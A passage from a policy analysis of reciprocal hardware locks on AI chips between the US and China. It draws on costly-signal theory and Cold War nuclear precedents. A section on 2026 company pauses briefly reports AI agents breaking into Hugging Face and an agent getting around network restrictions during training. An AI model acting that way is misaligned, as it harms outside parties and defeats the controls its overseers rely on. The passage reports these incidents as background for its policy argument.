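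A reciprocal lock would need a channel like this from its first day. If a signing office in Beijing lost power and American licenses went unsigned for a week, officials in Washington would need a quick way to find out that it was an accident.

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen he announced a narrower result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

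This goes somewhat beyond the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is still a promise that has almost no chance of being verified, because no foreign inspector will be in the room when an officer approves a strike. It puts no limit on chips, training or models, and the presidents did not settle their disputes over chip exports.

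McGuire had predicted roughly this. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence. On that view, competition between the two countries would defeat a proposal for matching locks however good the hardware was.

The Brookings Institution researchers who spoke to VOA also want to keep the aims small, but they are more open to expanding them later. Kyle Chan expects the talks to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. If she is right, negotiators who want a chip lock should start with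 incident reports and perhaps work up to sharing records about chips. McGuire's view implies that further cooperation may not be possible until one side changes how it sees the race.

The evidence so far slightly favors McGuire. Two months of talks added one unverifiable principle, and the United States introduced new chip restrictions three days before the presidents met. But two months is a short time for arms control talks, and neither government canceled the meeting over the restrictions or the Nvidia scandal.

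### What could change Washington's position

A serious accident is the most obvious possibility. Washington agreed to an incident channel shortly after the Hugging Face attack and the calls for regulation that followed. This is weak evidence that accidents move governments, but this moderate one achieved little, since Trump still refused to slow down. After a more serious accident, the White House would have to conclude that the next one could be catastrophic and that American rules alone would not prevent it. Officials might just as easily conclude that the United States needs to stay ahead.

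Chinese progress could also make a lock more attractive to Washington. In the model above, the United States becomes interested when China's chance of winning rises past about a quarter. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 does not suggest a chance that high, though its optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 might. To be ready by then, a negotiator would watch Chinese memory production and start work on the lock hardware well before production figures became alarming.

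The new Congress could limit AI at home, which would change the politics of a lock. Today a lock would restrict something American companies are free to do. If Congress had already capped the largest training runs, companies would want China to face the same cap, and they would benefit from a way to check that it did. The exit poll and Warren's promise to fight for tougher rules suggest that domestic limits are possible. But Trump could veto them, and a Democratic majority of 56 would need 11 Republicans to override him in the Senate.

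Experience with less restrictive hardware mechanisms might also help. If the Chip Security Act passes and a few million exported chips report their locations without trouble, it will no longer be true that such mechanisms are untested. Foster's licensing bill would test something much closer to a real lock. This experience would remove a technical objection but not the political one, because it wouldn't make anyone in Washington more willing to trust China to keep an agreement.

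### What could change Beijing's position

Beijing might become more interested in matching locks if it lost access to American computing power. The November rule on remote access is a first step toward that. According to Lau and colleagues, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. If China lost all computing power from American-designed chips, its total in 2027 would fall from the 8.8 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expects to about 3.1 million. The actual loss would be smaller, because smuggled chips already in China would keep working. Beijing's handling of the H200 also suggests that it would tolerate a considerable shortage of computing power before it would depend on American chips.

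The type of lock probably matters more to China than to the United States. The regulator's complaint in 2025 was about tracking and remote shutdown by a foreign power acting alone. A jointly designed lock would avoid the most serious of these objections if it only proved how a chip was used, stayed in a building China controls, and could not stop the chip. This is a guess based on the complaint, since no Chinese official is known to have called such a design acceptable. Washington could test it with little effort by proposing that engineers from both countries study a prototype together.

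Beijing asks for relief from export controls more openly than for anything else. He Weiwen, a scholar at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new restrictions. The two governments made a similar trade in late 2025, when Trump suspended for one year a rule that extended export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, which American industry needs. Each side could see whether the other was complying and could restore its own controls within days.

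The most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing in exchange for accepting a lock is probably chipmaking equipment or permission to service it, because China needs that more than it wants Nvidia's chips. But this offer would also do the most to help China leave the agreement later. The MATCH Act could prevent Washington from making it, since a president who has to enforce equipment controls on a fixed schedule cannot easily promise to relax them.

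## Deciding whether the leader could lock its chips first and alone

Matching locks require both governments to agree, and neither appears willing yet. The United States could try to start the exchange by locking some of its own chips and inviting China to follow. A president could do part of this without the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs, but the United States would be giving something up before China had promised anything.

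There are at least four ways to go first. From cheapest to costliest:

1. Inactive hardware: new American accelerators come with guarantee processors and secure enclosures, but no rule is switched on.
2. A lock on a small share of chips: the rules apply to perhaps 1 to 10 percent of American accelerators, such as those in government research centers.
3. A time-limited lock: most American chips obey a rule, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, until a fixed date. If China has not replied by then, the rule lapses.
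4. An open-ended lock with foreign-held keys: American chips need Beijing's signature to keep running, and there is no end date.

The time-limited lock frees the chip at the deadline, so a cheater wants the onboard clock to run fast. This is the opposite of an ordinary operating license, which stops the chip when it expires and so gives a cheater a reason to slow the clock. Until the deadline, the guarantee processor would reject any attempt to remove the rule, even by Washington, which makes the lock stronger than a promise.

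### What Beijing would learn from each version

Beijing doesn't know whether Washington plans to use its lead to coerce China. A promise of restraint doesn't help, because a government planning coercion would make the same promise. Locking US chips reassures Beijing only if a government planning coercion would be less willing to do it than a restrained one. Political scientists call an action that separates the two a costly signal.

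Suppose Beijing starts out thinking that either kind of government is equally likely. If a restrained government would take a certain step with probability a, and an exploitative one with probability b, then after seeing the step Beijing should believe that Washington is restrained with probability

a / (a + b)

The probabilities in the table are invented, but they show the problem.

| Version | Restrained government would do it | Exploitative government would do it | Beijing's belief that Washington is restrained |
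|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive hardware | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| Lock on 10 percent of chips | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Six-month lock on large training runs | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Open-ended lock, keys in Beijing | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |

The signal gets stronger down the table, but the chance that anyone would send it falls.

Beijing would learn almost nothing about American intentions from inactive hardware, since it adds only a few percent to the price of a chip and uses no computing power. The hardware would mainly save time later, because millions of American chips would already contain the parts if the two governments reached an agreement in, say, 2032. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range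 missiles before their more important long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly.

Dormant locks could also alarm Beijing, whose internet regulator has accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips. Washington could reduce that risk by publishing the locks' design and fitting them only to chips meant for American data centers. Smugglers would probably get some of those chips into China anyway, and Chinese engineers could then check the hardware.

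Locking a small share of chips isn't much more convincing, because a government planning to exploit its lead could easily give up that share. Epoch AI estimates that 14 million H100-equivalents are in American hands and 1.7 million are in China. Locking 10 percent would leave the United States with 12.6 million, still over seven times China's stock. It would have to lock 51 percent to bring its advantage down to four times.

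Which chips are locked may matter more than how many. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between limiting a state's overall AI capabilities and promising that those capabilities won't threaten another state's sovereignty, for instance by undermining its nuclear deterrent. They expect leading states to vastly prefer the second kind of guarantee, because it lets them keep most of the benefits of AI. Locking only military research clusters would sacrifice few of those benefits, but it would probably be a weak guarantee, because the other 90 percent of American chips could do the same research without a lock. Aarne and Petrie also think that verifying such a promise could eventually require monitoring a state's entire research system.

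A time-limited lock on large training runs is the first version that would require a real sacrifice. It would also be a bigger sacrifice for an exploitative government than for a restrained one, because companies could still serve their customers while work on the next generation of models slowed down. The signal would be weaker if research could continue in other ways. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state under a training cap could use its spare computing power to run AI research assistants, which would find better algorithms and get more out of each permitted run.

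Even a convincing signal is evidence only about the present American government, so Fearon's commitment problem remains, because later governments could act differently. Only the open-ended lock with keys held by China would bind them too. That lock meets the costly-signal test almost perfectly, but a restrained government would refuse it, as an exploitative one would, because China could shut down American data centers while its own kept running.

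### How a rival with its own factories could take the benefit

If the United States locks its chips first, China could benefit from the American slowdown and do nothing in return. Because China makes its own accelerators, Washington's main threat is to end its own restraint.

A simple calculation shows why the end date matters. Let b be the value to China of one term of American restraint, and c the cost of replying with restraint of its own. China counts the next term at a fraction δ of the present one, partly because the arrangement might not survive that long. If China ignores a time-limited lock, it gets b once and then nothing. If it replies, it gets b − c in every term, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ). Replying is better when

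c < δb

With δ at 0.9, China should reply unless its loss from replying would exceed 90 percent of the benefit. If Beijing expects the next American president to cancel everything, δ might be 0.5, and China would reply only if the loss were less than half the benefit. With an open-ended lock, China gets the benefit b every term whether or not it replies, so it has no reason to reply if doing so involves any loss.

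This is too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that the benefit disappears when the lock lapses, but China would keep whatever ground it had gained. How much ground depends on the length of the term and the severity of the rule. Scher and colleagues' estimate implies an American lead of about six months. If American progress fell to a fraction f of its normal speed for T months, and Chinese progress did not change, the remaining lead would be about

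6 − (1 − f)T months

To keep at least half of its lead, the United States could halt for three months, run at half speed for six, or run at three-quarters speed for a year. Nobody knows how much a given ceiling on training would slow progress, so Washington would have to start with a mild one.

China's factories would be of limited use during a six-month lock, because extra wafers started on the day of the American announcement would probably not become finished Ascend chips before the lock ended. A lock lasting several years would give China time to build more factories as well as make more chips.

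### What happened when states went first

The American psychologist Charles Osgood argued in the early 1960s that a state could calm an arms race by announcing a small concession, carrying it out on schedule, and making a larger one only if the other side responded. Throughout, the state would keep enough weapons to punish an attack. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did too. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded within five days, and that August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests.

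Later attempts had mixed results. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, studied why unilateral steps succeed or fail, using an American renunciation from 1969, a Soviet test moratorium that began in 1985, and the nuclear cuts of 1991. It cautions that three American and Soviet examples support only general hypotheses.

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines. The United States then destroyed its stocks without international inspectors to confirm it. The renunciation helped bring about a 1972 convention that banned the weapons but included no inspections. The National Security Archive (2001) published declassified documents on Nixon's decision, including the Army's official history of the program.

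The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Going first weakened the United States little militarily, since it still had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones would be of much use, but for nearly twenty years it underestimated the danger it faced.

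This case is the best historical support for the objection that a rival will benefit from the leader's restraint without reciprocating. It isn't evidence that restraint made Soviet behavior worse, because the Soviet program began long before Nixon's decision. The Soviet Union had its own laboratories and could hide their work. A hidden Ascend production line would be larger and need more suppliers, but Washington would still have to judge whether an apparent reciprocal lock was genuine.

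### Eighteen months without Soviet tests

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests is the closest precedent for a time-limited lock. The Soviet Union stopped testing on August 6, 1985, at first until the end of the year, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, and Time magazine called the freeze "rather self-serving". On December 5, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. According to Time, the administration suddenly began to listen, because Moscow had for 25 years refused to let foreigners near its most sensitive military sites.

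That reaction fits the theory of costly signals quite well, although Washington still did not join the moratorium. Almost any Soviet government could stop testing for five months, but accepting inspectors would be much harder for one that meant to cheat.

Gorbachev extended the moratorium on nuclear tests until March 31, 1986, and then said it would last until the next American test (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*). The United States kept testing, but the Soviet Union did not resume. Gorbachev renewed the halt in May and again in August, and by then the United States had little reason to take a Soviet deadline seriously.

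Scientists found ways to check the halt. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). In July, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk.

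A few weeks later, a seismic disturbance near another Soviet test area, Novaya Zemlya, looked suspicious because earthquakes are rare there. Smith explains in *Geosciences* that regional measurements could not identify the cause, but recordings from distant stations eventually showed it was an earthquake. A lock would probably produce similar false alarms, for example when a data center lost power and its chips stopped reporting. Even an honest state might not be able to explain an ambiguous event within a six-month deadline.

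Better seismic measurements would not have been enough to secure a test ban, because the American government wanted to keep testing. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the US–Soviet talks on verifying test limits from 1982 to 1990, argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. Chinese officials who disliked a lock could likewise treat any doubt about American chips as a fatal flaw, and American officials could do the same with doubts about China's reply.

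The moratorium also became harder to defend at home. American government analysts described the strain in an August 1986 paper, now declassified, in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file on Gorbachev's speeches. Nikolay Chervov, the Soviet General Staff's spokesman on arms control, had said that a side fell significantly behind when it stopped testing, although he thought the political benefits outweighed this. The commentator Aleksandr Bovin said he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". Gorbachev assured the public on television that he would not risk the country's security.

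In a secret memo in December 1986, five senior Soviet officials counted 23 American tests during the Soviet halt and warned that further restraint might harm Soviet security (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, to keep it near its old level, and to stop again whenever the United States did. The public statement ten days later put the American total at 24, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The Soviet Union tested again in February 1987, after halting for about 18 months without the United States doing the same.

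The effort did some good. The officials who wanted to resume testing said the moratorium had been very important politically, and they designed their plan to preserve that benefit. Van der Vink and Paine report that the talks on older test limits had produced new verification procedures by 1990. But the moratorium was only one of many changes in Soviet policy, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

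### The fast reply of 1991

On September 27, 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two sides removed thousands of warheads from service, much faster than they could have negotiated a treaty.

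Neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Yet neither country gave up much in the exchange. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the United States had little use for short-range weapons in Europe. After a failed coup that August, both governments also worried about Soviet warheads scattered across republics that were about to become independent.

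Gorbachev's 1991 reply shows that a unilateral step can work quickly when the other side already wants to do something similar. It is much weaker evidence of whether a state will give up something it values. The Soviet moratorium is a better test of that, and the other side did not halt in return. For chip locks, the 1991 case suggests starting with hardware or inspections that China might want for its own reasons, such as better protection against model theft.

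### Why chips are harder to give up

In all three cases, the state that went first kept a nuclear deterrent, so it could still threaten devastating retaliation if the other side cheated. The United States would also keep its nuclear weapons after locking its chips, but threatening to use them would be a poor response to a rival that was merely pulling ahead in AI. Aarne and Petrie worry that AI could eventually undermine nuclear deterrence, which would remove the protection that made the earlier concessions tolerable.

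The nuclear weapons were also losing value or had limited uses. A nuclear artillery shell earns nothing in storage and destroying it saves money, whereas an AI accelerator earns money every day and American companies keep buying more. The Soviet Union could resume nuclear testing in 1987 with much the same arsenal it had in 1985, but a few months of restraint in AI could have lasting effects because advances in AI can speed up further AI research.

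Ownership further weakens the comparison with biological weapons. Nixon could order the Army to stop making them because the program belonged to the government, but private companies own most American accelerators and would want either compensation or a law that imposed the same restriction on all of them.

### Companies that paused on their own in 2026

AI companies have recently shown that they can pause work without requiring rivals to do the same, even in a fierce race. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September it paused other work with its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions during training. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company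 made its pause conditional on China stopping too.

These pauses were responses to the companies' own safety problems, and they delayed the companies' work by weeks rather than years. Each company could also end its pause whenever it chose. OpenAI restarted its largest run without seeking outside permission. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

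Unlike a company's pause, a time-limited state lock could not be removed early when a competitor caught up. It would also cover every American company, so none would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying. A company's pause is a weak signal to Beijing because Chinese officials cannot check it or stop the company from ending it the next day. Still, the pauses suggest that Washington could find some industry support for a short restriction that applied to everyone.

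### What Washington could keep up, and for how long

Inactive hardware is the only version of a unilateral lock that could plausibly last through several administrations, because no company would lose computing power and Congress is already considering hardware that tracks exported chips. Nvidia would still object to any hardware that could become a kill switch, so the first parts should be able to prove how a chip was used but not stop the chip. The United States could continue without a response from China. If Chinese engineers agreed to examine the design with American engineers, that would justify trying a small active lock.

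A lock on a small share of American chips could probably last a year or two if it covered only government-owned computers, which a president can restrict without ordering companies to do anything. Opponents could stop it through the budget, but they would have trouble arguing that it had ended the country's lead. To expand the lock, the United States should ask China to put the same kind of lock on an equal number or percentage of its Ascend chips and let Americans test a random sample.

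The time-limited lock is the most useful version that a government might adopt, though not under present policy. Adoption would probably require a serious accident or a domestic limit on training that was already binding on companies. Even then, six months looks like a realistic first term, with a ceiling mild enough to shorten the lead by no more than a month or two. The add-on hardware for it might exist by late 2028 at the earliest.

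For a second term, Beijing would have to accept the same ceiling for its largest declared training centers, hand over a register of its Ascend chips and lithography machines, and admit inspectors to at least one chip-packaging line. A statement or another round of talks would not be enough. Accepting the ceiling would show restraint, and the register and inspections would give Washington its first independent evidence of how quickly China could escape the limits. If inspectors confirmed the register during the second term, the two governments could start negotiating permanent locks for both sides.

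If Beijing did not reply, Washington should let the lock lapse on the announced date and offer to restore it whenever China was ready. The Soviet officials proposed almost the same thing in 1986, but only after Gorbachev had repeatedly extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing even though the United States had not matched it. If Washington kept extending its lock, Beijing would learn that it could wait instead of replying.

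No American president is likely to let China hold the keys to locked American chips indefinitely while Chinese chips remain unlocked. Locking first on those terms would give China its strongest reason to keep its own factories out of any agreement.
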